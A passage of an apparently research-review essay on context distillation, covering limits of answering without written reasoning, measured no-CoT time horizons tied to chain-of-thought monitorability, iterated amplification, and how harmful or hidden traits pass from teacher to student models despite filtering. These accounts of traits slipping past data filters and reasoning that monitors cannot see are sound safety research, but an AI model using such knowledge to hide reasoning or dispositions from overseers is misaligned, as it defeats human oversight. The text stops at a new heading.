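Li and colleagues (2024) assumed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the model's internal numbers have a fixed precision. Without written steps, such a model can solve only what fixed-depth circuits without majority gates can solve, and those circuits can't count. The answers to the coin questions that Yu and colleagues used depend on whether the number of flips is odd, and no such circuit of reasonable size can determine that for a long list. A model with the finer precision assumed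 in the earlier result can count, so it could in principle answer in one pass.

Li and colleagues also proved that, by writing T steps, the model can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. The model writes the output of one gate per token, looking back at the earlier outputs it needs. In their experiments, which included repeated squaring and combining a series of rearrangements, writing out the steps helped most on models with few layers.

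The limits hold for a Transformer with any weights, so they apply to every training method. The positive results are weaker because they show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. Bai and colleagues found that direct training failed to teach multiplication to a two-layer model, even though two layers were enough for it.

The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, so they don't give the length at which a particular model will fail. A large model has dozens of layers and may handle long inputs before it fails. Some of the limits also rest on conjectures. Merrill and Sabharwal's claim that a model can solve more problems if it writes intermediate text in proportion to the input's length assumes that fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can't do certain step-by-step tasks. Theorists believed this but had not proved it when the paper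 was written.

### How much can a shallow model get right?

Fixed-depth circuits may fail on a few rare inputs to a problem but solve nearly all the others. He and colleagues therefore measure a task by its ceiling, the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. If the ceiling is close to 100%, a direct answer can be right on nearly all inputs, even though no single pass solves every case. If it is 60%, direct answers will be wrong on at least 40% of inputs. On the hardest tasks, the ceiling is no higher than the accuracy of guessing.

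The ceiling also limits how well a model can imitate written reasoning without doing it. Suppose a model that writes its steps scores 95% on a task with a ceiling of 60%. He and colleagues proved that the distribution of chains of thought from any fixed-depth computation must differ from that model's by at least 0.35, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. This applies directly to a student that tries to predict all of the teacher's reasoning at once, and also to latent methods that use a fixed number of vectors, because a fixed number of passes still has a fixed depth.

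Researchers tested the theory on a task that works like shuffling cards. The model reads a list of rearrangements of five cards, each drawn from a set of 60 rearrangements, and must give the result of applying them in order. Four-layer models that wrote down the running result after each step got every answer right on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers erased the written steps, accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the same as guessing. This also happened after reinforcement learning with each of three algorithms. Models trained without written steps did well on short lists, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain length, and adding layers increased that length.

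The same group erased the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of maths problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did no harm, but shuffling its individual tokens did as much damage as erasing it. The final pass apparently needs only to find the results in the text, and it can do that with the sentences out of order. (Nobody knows the ceiling for competition maths. These models had also trained to rely on their reasoning, so the drop doesn't show how well a student trained to answer directly could do.)

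### Stored answers and shortcuts

Context distillation changes a model's weights but not its number of layers, so it can't supply depth that the model lacks. It can still raise the student's score by storing answers. If the 64 slips never change, the student only has to remember 64 facts, one for each starting box. But if every question comes with a new shuffle, there are about 10⁸⁹ possible lists, which is far too many to memorise.

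Training can also teach shortcuts that give the right answer in common cases. The boxes form loops, and 64 steps bring you back to box 1 whenever its loop has 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 boxes. In a random shuffle, that loop is equally likely to have any length from 1 to 64. A model that ignores the slips and always answers "box 1" will be right 7 times in 64, or 11% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. Several such shortcuts, each covering different cases, could add up to a respectable score.

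A developer can expose the shortcut by changing the number of steps from 64 to 67. At 67 steps, "box 1" is right only when the slip in box 1 names box 1, which happens on average once in 64 shuffles. A model that follows the slips should be about as accurate at 67 steps as at 64.

Much longer inputs are a harder test. A model that writes out each lookup can handle them by writing more. A model that answers directly will fail at some length, even with a sound procedure such as doubling, because the procedure eventually needs more rounds than the model has layers. If adding layers lets the model handle longer inputs, as it did with the cards, the model was probably doing the real calculation until it ran out of layers. Deng's group did not test its multiplication models on numbers longer than those in the training data.

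### Measuring what models can do without writing

Real models keep getting better at answering hard questions directly, and several groups have tried to measure the improvement. Greenblatt tested models on the generated sums and 907 fairly easy competition problems, about 600 from an American contest for middle-school pupils and about 300 from Hungarian high-school contests. He found that recent models do better on maths when the prompt repeats the problem several times or ends with filler tokens that carry no information.

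Filler tokens in the prompt give the model more positions to compute at during the same pass, but they add no depth. Any gain from them must therefore come from parallel computation, which is consistent with the theorems.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, extended this work to 43 benchmarks in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It measured the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. When GPT-5.5 answered directly, its horizon was 3 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under a minute to about an hour.

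In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* repeated the test with OpenAI's newer model on 37 of these benchmarks. The prompt told Astra to give its final answer as the very first token, and the researchers checked that it had produced no hidden reasoning. Some of the scores, in percent:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63 | 100 |
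| ARC-AGI-1, abstract pattern puzzles | 28 | 92 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Hash functions | 4 | 20 |
| KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle | 3 | 15 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. The perfect score on lookups is impressive, but ten lookups would take only four rounds of doubling, and a large model might also be able to do them one after another. A test with hundreds of lookups would give a better idea of where the limit is. The low scores on grid puzzles and hash functions fit the theory reasonably well, although these scores went up too. People solve a grid puzzle by fixing one square and working out the others from it, and a typical hash function scrambles its input in rounds that each need the result of the last.

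Filler helped Astra as well. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each competition problem raised its score by about 12 points. Filler helped less on hash functions, by about 4 points, and it lowered the model's score on one test of strategic reasoning.

These results are hard to reduce to a single time horizon because Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks. The usual method fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer, and with so many near-perfect scores the curve barely falls. It gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, which the researchers did not believe. When they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all, the horizon fell to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which its scores barely varied gave 9 minutes. Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes, within a range of 8 minutes to an hour.

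The horizon also depends heavily on the required reliability. The same fit gave 19 minutes for a 50% chance of success but only a minute and a half for an 80% chance. Even so, Astra is far ahead of what the same researchers expected earlier in 2026, when they forecast that horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has measured the same ability on competition maths alone. In September it put Astra's horizon at about 30 minutes, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots the horizons of successive models by release date. According to the essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, the Institute warned that the 30-minute figure may be too high, because Astra could have seen some of the test problems in training. The Institute also had little time for the tests.

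The Institute published a fuller report in December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the report found that Astra directly solved problems that would take a student who is strong at competition maths about 40 minutes. The highest figure for the earlier models the Institute had tested was about 6 minutes. The 40-minute figure comes from press coverage and covers one model on one subject, but it is at the upper end of the range that the independent researchers found with a much wider set of tasks.

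A student who takes 40 minutes to solve a problem spends much of that time trying one approach after another, checking sums and remembering useful facts. A network can do a lot of this at once, and the shortest solution may have only a few steps that depend on one another. Astra's 40-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that it fits 40 minutes of step-by-step work into one pass, and it doesn't show how Astra would do on a problem with a long run of dependent steps.

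Rising scores on direct answers also don't show that anyone has deliberately distilled written reasoning into the model. The ability to answer directly seems to come largely from better text prediction. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models whose base versions predict text better can do more without written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) names the same cause, along with some changes of architecture. One such change is recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers more than once per token, making each pass deeper. Astra uses a small amount of it, though OpenAI says this isn't why its reasoning has become harder to monitor. Better prediction and deeper passes could both improve direct answers in a model never trained on answers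 with the working removed, and nobody has shown how much such training has added.

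## Is this the distillation step of iterated amplification?

AI safety researchers had a use in mind for this kind of training before language models could write out useful reasoning. The training half of iterated amplification looks very much like context distillation, with the human expert and the copies of the model as the scaffold. How closely the two match depends mostly on where the better answer comes from.

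### The same model, used many times

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) begins with the difficulty of defining what a powerful AI system should do. A system that copies people can't improve on them, and a simple goal, such as keeping a bridge standing, leaves out almost everything else people care about. Christiano suggested defining a way to improve a system's behaviour, usually by running the system many times, instead of defining good behaviour directly.

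In his example, someone asks a question-answering system whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, and it replies "I don't know." A person then has twenty seconds to find a better answer with the system's help. They ask it how people measure solubility, then how much salt and how much sugar will dissolve in a litre of water. It answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so the person can reply that sugar is about six times more soluble.

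The system already had both figures, but the person came up with the plan of asking for them and compared them at the end. This process takes much longer than asking the system once. Distillation removes the extra time by training the system to give the improved answer as soon as it sees the question.

### Four processes at once

Christiano and colleagues built a working version of iterated amplification in 2018. They had in mind tasks like choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, where no program can score the answer, a person can't judge it reliably, and the results take years to arrive.

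In their notation, H is the human expert, X is the model, and Amplify^H(X) is H with several copies of X to consult. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a question with help from X. H asks a subquestion, X replies, and after a fixed number of these exchanges H gives a final answer. The software records all of H's decisions.
2. Another model, H′, trains to predict those decisions, meaning the subquestions and the final answers.
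3. H′ takes over H's role and answers many more questions with help from X. The software records each question with its final answer.
4. X trains to produce the final answer from the question alone.

Distillation happens in process 4. The loss is the usual one for hard targets:

L = −ln p_X( A | Q )

Q is the question, and A is the answer that H′ reached with X's help. Nobody supplies a correct answer. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), the combined answer serves as an approximation of the correct one.

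H′ exists to save the expert's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine replies, which should take far fewer examples than learning to answer the questions.

### Chasing a moving target

X starts with random weights, so at first its replies are useless and H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. It then starts to answer H's simplest subquestions correctly, which lets H answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to copy those answers too.

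One of the test tasks is the puzzle of the 64 numbered boxes described earlier, and H's rule for it is the doubling trick. To find where eight steps lead, H asks X where four steps lead, then where four more lead from there. If X can handle only four steps, H and X together can handle eight. Training on their answers teaches X to handle eight steps in one go, and the two together can then handle sixteen.

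Christiano and colleagues describe the helped system as "modestly smarter" than X at every stage. The lead stays modest because H splits each question only once and relies on the current X to answer the subquestions. Splitting every subquestion again, down to single slips, would give a much stronger target but would be inefficient on all the tasks they tried. Relying on X also limits accuracy. If X gets 98% of four-step questions right, and its errors are independent, the eight-step answers will be right only about 96% of the time, and X will do slightly worse because it is imitating them.

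Training can become unstable when the target depends on the student. Christiano and colleagues ran the copies of X on an average of its weights over roughly the last 1,000 training batches, and early tests suggested this was more stable than using the latest weights. Ye and colleagues later had a similar problem with on-policy distillation, where a frozen teacher worked far better on Sokoban than one that changed with the student.

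### Five toy tasks

In each task, X was given a large set of facts and had to answer questions about them. The last column shows how many times the researchers had to call on H.

| Task | What X has to find | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where up to 63 steps lead among 64 boxes | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of one of 64 variables, most of which depend on two others | 6,000 |
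| Wildcard search | The sum of the values attached to all six-digit binary numbers that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label on the group of linked points that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | 24,000 |

For comparison, they trained the same model directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Even on the most demanding task, H had to give hundreds of times fewer decompositions than that. X needed only somewhat more training steps to learn from the helped answers than from the correct ones.

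Each question also took about twice as much computation, because producing a helped answer took roughly as much as training on it. X and H′ each ran between 3 and 10 times to produce the answer, and X then trained on it about ten times.

The savings in labelled data are large partly because the tasks are artificial. Each rule for splitting a question fits in a few lines of code, and a program played the part of H. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". H could also look up individual facts without error. And a Transformer can do at least two of the tasks, the box puzzle and the wildcard sum, largely in parallel. We can therefore learn little from the results about questions whose helped answers rest on a long run of dependent steps.

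### Matching the parts

| Iterated amplification | Context distillation |
|---|---|
| H with copies of X | The teacher, which is the model with its scaffold |
| X alone | The student |
| The subquestions and X's replies | The text that the scaffold adds, such as a plan or a chain of thought |
| The final answer | The part of the teacher's output that the student trains on |
| The set of questions X trains on | The input distribution |
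| H′, which imitates H | No counterpart in most methods, since a fixed prompt does this work |

Of the four kinds of scaffold, a procedure of several model calls most closely matches iterated amplification. System 2 distillation keeps only the procedure's answer, just as process 4 does, and Branch-Solve-Merge splits a question and combines the partial answers in nearly the same way as H.

A prompt or a document is a looser match for amplification, because it gives the model information rather than extra computation. Christiano's definition of amplification allows any available tool. But two researchers wrote Anthropic's fourteen sample conversations once, in advance, whereas H responds to each question and to each reply from X.

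Context distillation most closely matches the distillation step of iterated amplification when the model produces the better answers itself, by running for longer or more times, and no outside score selects them. Yu and colleagues kept the majority answer from repeated runs, without an answer key. Ye and colleagues let a model draw lessons from its own unchecked solutions. Self-distillation with a worked solution in the teacher's context doesn't meet these conditions, since somebody must already have solved the problem.

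### Three ways in which the match fails

Christiano and colleagues say that the human must be involved because nothing else in the scheme defines a good answer. In the transit example, H decides how much a cheaper system is worth if it serves some neighbourhoods badly, and X is supposed to learn those values along with the facts. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* points out that the human also takes part every time a new model replaces the old one.

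In System 2 distillation, people write the prompts and the model does the rest. A majority vote then stands in for judgement. On coin flips that is harmless, because the question has a right answer and the only issue is whether the model finds it. On the transit question, a vote among copies of the model would simply return whatever values the model already had. (The 2018 experiments also lacked human judgement, but their program at least split each question correctly every time.)

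Breadth is another difference. X has to help with anything H might ask, so Christiano and colleagues wanted it to learn a broad set of tasks. The student that learned the last-letters puzzle from 200 questions in one format can't serve as a general assistant. Snell's experiments with addition suggest that a general model is also harder to train than a specialist.

The training questions also have to include the subquestions. If X trained only on eight-step box questions, it would never learn to answer the four-step ones, so H would get random replies and the answers it wrote with X's help would be useless. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose their questions so that every subquestion came up reasonably often in training.

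This matters less for a language model, which can usually answer the subquestions before distillation, so a single round can work without training on them. But the student doesn't get any better at them. Meta's student judge was trained only on final verdicts, not on planning a comparison or scoring a single criterion, which are the calls that Branch-Solve-Merge makes.

### Distilling a search into a network

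An early and very successful version of the same training step came from board games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called their method expert iteration. The expert is a slow search through possible moves, and the apprentice is a neural network that learns to choose the expert's move without searching. They used Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board.

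For each position, the search simulated 10,000 games, devoting more of them to the moves that seemed to be working. Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict the move the search finally chose (a hard target) and another to predict the share of simulations that went to each move (a soft target). The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on soft targets was 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. If two moves are almost equally good, a soft target penalises the network very little for preferring the wrong one, so training can concentrate on the positions where the choice matters.

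They then had the network play, ran the search on the resulting positions, and trained the network on the search's outputs, as in DAgger. This added 120 points. Without searching, the final network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, so one round of distillation had recovered essentially all of the search's strength.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used an independently developed version of the same idea. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports ratings for its network with and without search. On the paper's rating scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

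| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network with search | 5,185 |

By these ratings, the network alone would win more than a third of its games against AlphaGo Fan, which used search. It would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against its own full system, if the scale holds over such a large gap.

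This gap doesn't mean that the distillation failed. In Hex, the network was copying a fixed search that didn't use the network. AlphaGo Zero's search used the network to decide which moves to explore, so every improvement in the network also strengthened the search it was learning to copy. The test also gave the search five seconds per move, compared with about 0.4 seconds in training, so the network faced a stronger player than the one it had learned to copy. Even so, a network's direct answers can be very good and still fall far below what it achieves with search.

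### Who decides what counts as winning?

In both games, the rules provide an outside score. The Hex search played each simulated game to its end and counted the wins. AlphaGo Zero's search stopped earlier and used the network's own estimate of who was ahead, but the training loss tied that estimate to real results:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ · ln pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares v, the network's prediction of the winner, with z, the actual winner. The second is the distillation term, which trains the network's probability pₐ for each move to match πₐ, the probability the search gave it. The third keeps the weights θ small. Process 4 in iterated amplification has a counterpart to the second term but not to the first.

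In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano called AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept for his scheme, with search as the amplification step. A commenter objected that somebody always wins a simulated game, even if both sides play badly, so the search keeps getting reliable information. Christiano agreed that this makes AlphaGo Zero "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the toy experiments. In his scheme, if H and X settle on a wrong answer about a transit system, there is no game result to correct them.

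He didn't want to fix this by adding a score, because he was trying to avoid using one. A search that optimizes for a simple goal is fine in Go, where winning is all that anyone wants, but in the real world it would sacrifice everything the goal leaves out.

By this distinction, the best-of-N method BOND is closer to expert iteration, because its target depends on a reward model's ranking. Sessa and colleagues present it as a form of iterated amplification. Reward models usually learn from people's preferences, so human judgement plays a part, but that judgement is fixed before training starts, and nobody breaks the question into parts.

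### Learning from a weaker critic

The closest recent case brings back something like an overseer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a strong model with criticism from a weaker one, which stands in for a person supervising a system more capable than they are. The critic can just point out that a condition is missing or that the reasoning looks incomplete, without having to solve the problem itself.

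They first checked that such criticism helps when the strong model simply reads it and revises. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a 14-billion-weight model got at least one answer right in sixteen attempts on 83.8% of questions, and on 90.4% when it revised each attempt after a critique from a 3.8-billion-weight model. That comparison favours the critic, since each revised answer takes two attempts by the strong model. Eight revised answers against sixteen plain ones is fairer, and there the lead shrinks to 86.4% against 83.8%. On a test of following instructions it remained large, at 88.1% against 77.8%, and on competition maths the plain answers were slightly ahead. (None of the comparisons had the strong model revise without a critique, so some of the gain may come from having a second try.)

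Training then tries to build the benefit into the strong model:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model writes a critique of each.
2. The strong model revises each answer in the light of its critique.
3. A filter keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.
4. A frozen copy of the strong model, with the critique in its context, scores the original answer token by token. The student, which is the same model without the critique, trains to match those scores with the reverse KL.

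This is on-policy self-distillation with the critique as privileged information. The method uses the revised answer only to choose which critiques to keep, never as training text.

Jin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to follow instructions and a 4-billion-parameter model to answer science questions. The figures are percentages over eight attempts per question.

| Test | Before | Best during training | At the end |
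|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, average | 61.6 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| Instructions, at least one of eight right | 76.0 | 80.4 | 78.2 |
| Science, average | 38.2 | 42.7 | 39.3 |
| Science, at least one of eight right | 70.2 | 76.9 | 76.9 |

The gain on instructions is solid. The headline 4.5-point improvement in the science average is the best of ten measurements on the 121 test questions, and only one point of it was left by the end of training. The chance of getting at least one right answer also varied a good deal, falling to 66.1% after the third pass through the data. This variation isn't surprising with only 129 training questions.

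It is also unclear how much the content of the critiques mattered. Shrestha and Tessier found that a student could learn more from a teacher that had solutions to the wrong problems, and Jin and colleagues don't report training a student with critiques of other questions.

The filter is the main difficulty in comparing this method to iterated amplification. It checks whether the revised answer is correct, which requires an answer key or a program that can test the answer. Jin and colleagues present their method as suited to settings where reliable labels may be unavailable, but an overseer without such labels couldn't run this check. The critic resembles H in giving advice without solving the problem, but the filter adds an external test of success, as winning does in Go.

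The method might still work without the filter. When the strong model revised its science answers using critiques picked at random from earlier attempts, it scored 87.4%, compared with 83.8% for sixteen plain answers. With critiques chosen because they had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, it scored 83.3%, about the same as with no critique. But these tests involved no training, and both trained models learned only from critiques that had passed the filter.

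Ye and Benton's story grader, described earlier, needed no answer key, since the expert's feedback was the only standard. But the expert could judge each story unaided, so the experiment left out the hard part of Christiano's proposal, in which the overseer needs the model's help to judge the answer at all.

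## What else does the student take from the teacher?

Iterated amplification relies on the student learning conduct as well as ability from its teacher. If a person working with copies of a model gives careful and honest answers, the model trained on those answers should be careful and honest too. The training loss can't guarantee this, since it covers only the training questions.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tested the assumption with a well-behaved teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini. They collected its answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned smaller open models on them. They then measured how often prompts in a separate test led to an unsafe answer. For o1-mini, the rate was 3.1%.

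| Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 |

Only the Llama change is small enough to be chance. The students also got worse at school maths.

One possible cause is that about a third of o1-mini's answers were careful discussions of a sensitive subject. A small model may learn from these to engage with such requests without learning the teacher's judgement about where to stop. Leaving these answers out of the training data reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. Another possible cause is that the training treated every answer from o1-mini as correct, so the students would also have learned any mistakes, as happened with the wrong Turkish and Urdu labels in the language-labelling tutorial.

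Good behaviour may also fail to spread beyond the training inputs. Qwen3-8B got worst in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, where its unsafe answers rose from 8.0% to 14.1%, and the training data contained no Swahili or Javanese. (Llama improved slightly in those two languages, so this isn't a general rule.)

A student can also lose safe behavior it already had while training on harmless data. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled a larger Gemma model into Gemma-2-2B on ordinary instructions. On one set of harmful requests, the student's rate of unsafe answers rose from 16.0% to 51.4%. Fine-tuning on the same data without a teacher raised the rate to 53.2%, so the teacher was probably not the cause. When the training text left out the markers that separate chat turns, distillation raised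 the rate only to 19.2%, but the student also gained much less from the training.

### A preference passed through numbers

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a trait that appears nowhere in its training data. They called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment:

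1. The teacher gets a system prompt saying that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. It continues lists of random numbers.
3. Software discards any answer that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. The student, which has the same starting weights but no prompt, fine-tunes on the lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal. A control student trains on numbers that the model wrote without the prompt.

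Cloud and colleagues found that students trained on numbers generated by a teacher often picked up the teacher's favourite animal. This is context distillation of a fixed prompt on inputs unrelated to the prompt. The researchers got similar results with code and chains of thought, and students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned.

The effect can be very large. In the repeat experiment, a control copy of Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, while a copy trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's number lists from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than guessing.

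The effect was also uneven. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored them. Preferences transferred more weakly through chess moves than through numbers, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues think this happens because a small change to a network's weights affects its answers on many subjects at once. Suppose the teacher is a tiny model with two weights, u and v, both starting at zero. Its preference for owls is u, and its preference for the number 87 is u + v. Training it to prefer owls raises u to 1, which also raises its preference for 87 to 1.

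The student starts with both weights at zero and trains only on the teacher's numbers. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student now matches the teacher on 87, and its liking for owls, u, has also risen to 0.5. If the leaning towards 87 were v − u instead, copying the same numbers would change u to −0.5 and make the student like owls less.

The general argument goes the same way. Let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the model's outputs for some input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step of size η, which reduces the squared difference, changes the student's weights by:

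Δ_student = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is:

Δ · Δ_student = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any input moves the student's weights partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst not at all. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the proof covers a single small step from shared starting weights, but real training takes many steps. The proof also doesn't establish how large the effect will be.

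In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the shared start matters, using versions of Pythia, a model with 160 million weights. Some versions began their original training from the same random weights, and some saw the same training text in a different order. The table covers students that trained on the teacher's numbers.

| What teacher and student share | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
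|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of text only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect is far stronger when the teacher and student start from the same weights, though this isn't essential. The strongest results between different models often needed such long training that the student's general language ability suffered. With on-policy distillation, however, preferences passed between models in 26 of 30 mismatched pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the student learned more from the other model than from a teacher built on its own weights.

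This kind of transfer is most likely when the teacher and student are the same model, as they often are in context distillation. A prompt meant to teach a returns policy could therefore also pass on an attitude its author never noticed, even through answers unrelated to that attitude.

### How fragile is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that preferences transferred best through medium-sized adapters trained with a common method called LoRA, and did not transfer at all when training changed every weight. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training changed every weight, but in a much smaller model.

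Whether a trait taken from the teacher shows up in the student also depends on the system prompt. One Qwen student was trained on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With that prompt in place, the student named wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers. With Qwen's usual prompt, it named them in only 0.9%, so a developer who tested it only with the usual prompt would have missed the change.

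Training data can carry traces of the teacher's hidden prompt even when the student shows no change. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers the prompt from the data, even where students trained on it hardly changed.

### From favourite animals to harmful behaviour

A disposition to give dangerous advice can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless liking for owls. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, which made it harmful more widely. They then used this model to teach fresh copies of the original, using harmless prompts and filtering the teacher's text. On average, 6.7% of the original model's test answers were coherent but harmful, compared with 83.3%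 of the teachers' answers.

| How the student trained | Varied harmless prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| On the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On the teacher's probabilities for that text | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| On-policy | 67.2 | 24.5 |

Even the on-policy student, which trained on none of the teacher's text, became about ten times as likely to give harmful answers. Askin and colleagues discarded the 15% to 20% of student answers that a filter flagged, to test whether the teacher was only encouraging bad answers the student already gave occasionally. The student ended up just as misaligned. Training on maths problems passed on much less of the harm, even with over six times as many examples.

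The teacher's behavior can also pass to a different model through correct answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B to handle conflicts between a goal and people's safety in opposite ways. The cautious version avoided the harmful option in 56% of test cases, and the reckless version did so in 25%. Both then answered the same science and technical questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the ones both had answered correctly.

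Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7% of cases when trained on the cautious teacher's answers and 31.0% when trained on the reckless teacher's. The gap was nearly as large for IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, at 51.5% and 28.1%. It remained when another model rewrote the answers. Later safety training made the reckless teacher's students more cautious, but still less cautious than the unmodified teacher's students. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and there was no consistent link between the teacher and how often students complied with openly harmful requests.

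### Leaving an ability behind

Distillation can also fail to pass on something the teacher has. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used this failure to remove unwanted abilities. Existing "unlearning" methods train a model not to show an ability, but a few steps of further training usually bring it back.

Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, used an unlearning method to suppress its Korean, and then distilled it into a new network that started from random weights. The student kept the English but relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher, and in some tests almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on Korean. The same approach worked for removing multiplication and division, though less well when the unlearning had also damaged addition and subtraction.

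The starting weights mattered here too. Lee and colleagues also trained the original bilingual model to imitate a model that had never seen Korean. The two models came to produce nearly identical outputs, but the bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly, so its weights had kept the ability.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one instead and repairing it by distillation:

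θ_new = (1 − α) θ_old + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to erase. A larger α removes the ability more thoroughly but requires more training to repair the rest. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. On Gemma-2-2B, where the aim was to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks, the method lowered the score on a general-knowledge exam by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues attribute this drop to too little repair training.

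In context distillation, the student usually starts with the teacher's weights. A student that has learned to follow a prohibition without seeing it in the prompt may therefore still have the forbidden ability, and further training could bring it back.

### Does good conduct carry over?

Students can learn good behaviour from a teacher in the same ways as bad behaviour. Askin and colleagues took models that they had made harmful and trained them on varied prompts with a well-behaved teacher. All three training methods made the students almost as well-behaved as the original model, whereas harmful teachers had passed on only part of their harmfulness. Askin and colleagues suggest that good behaviour returned so easily because the students had already had extensive safety training. If so, the result is weaker evidence that a teacher can instil good behaviour in a model that never had it.

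The students that Tang and Yen trained from the cautious teacher became more cautious, but they also gave up their goals more often when only property was at risk. The caution spread further than it should have, as it did when researchers trained Gemma to be risk-averse.

On this evidence, distillation tends to make a student behave more like its teacher, but it does not reliably preserve the teacher's behaviour. A student with the same weights as its teacher starts with that teacher's safety training. But o1-mini's students got worse while imitating mostly safe answers, and students of harmful teachers got worse when trained on text that had passed a safety filter. Checking the teacher's answers is therefore a poor substitute for testing the student.

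### Changing the prompt between teacher and student

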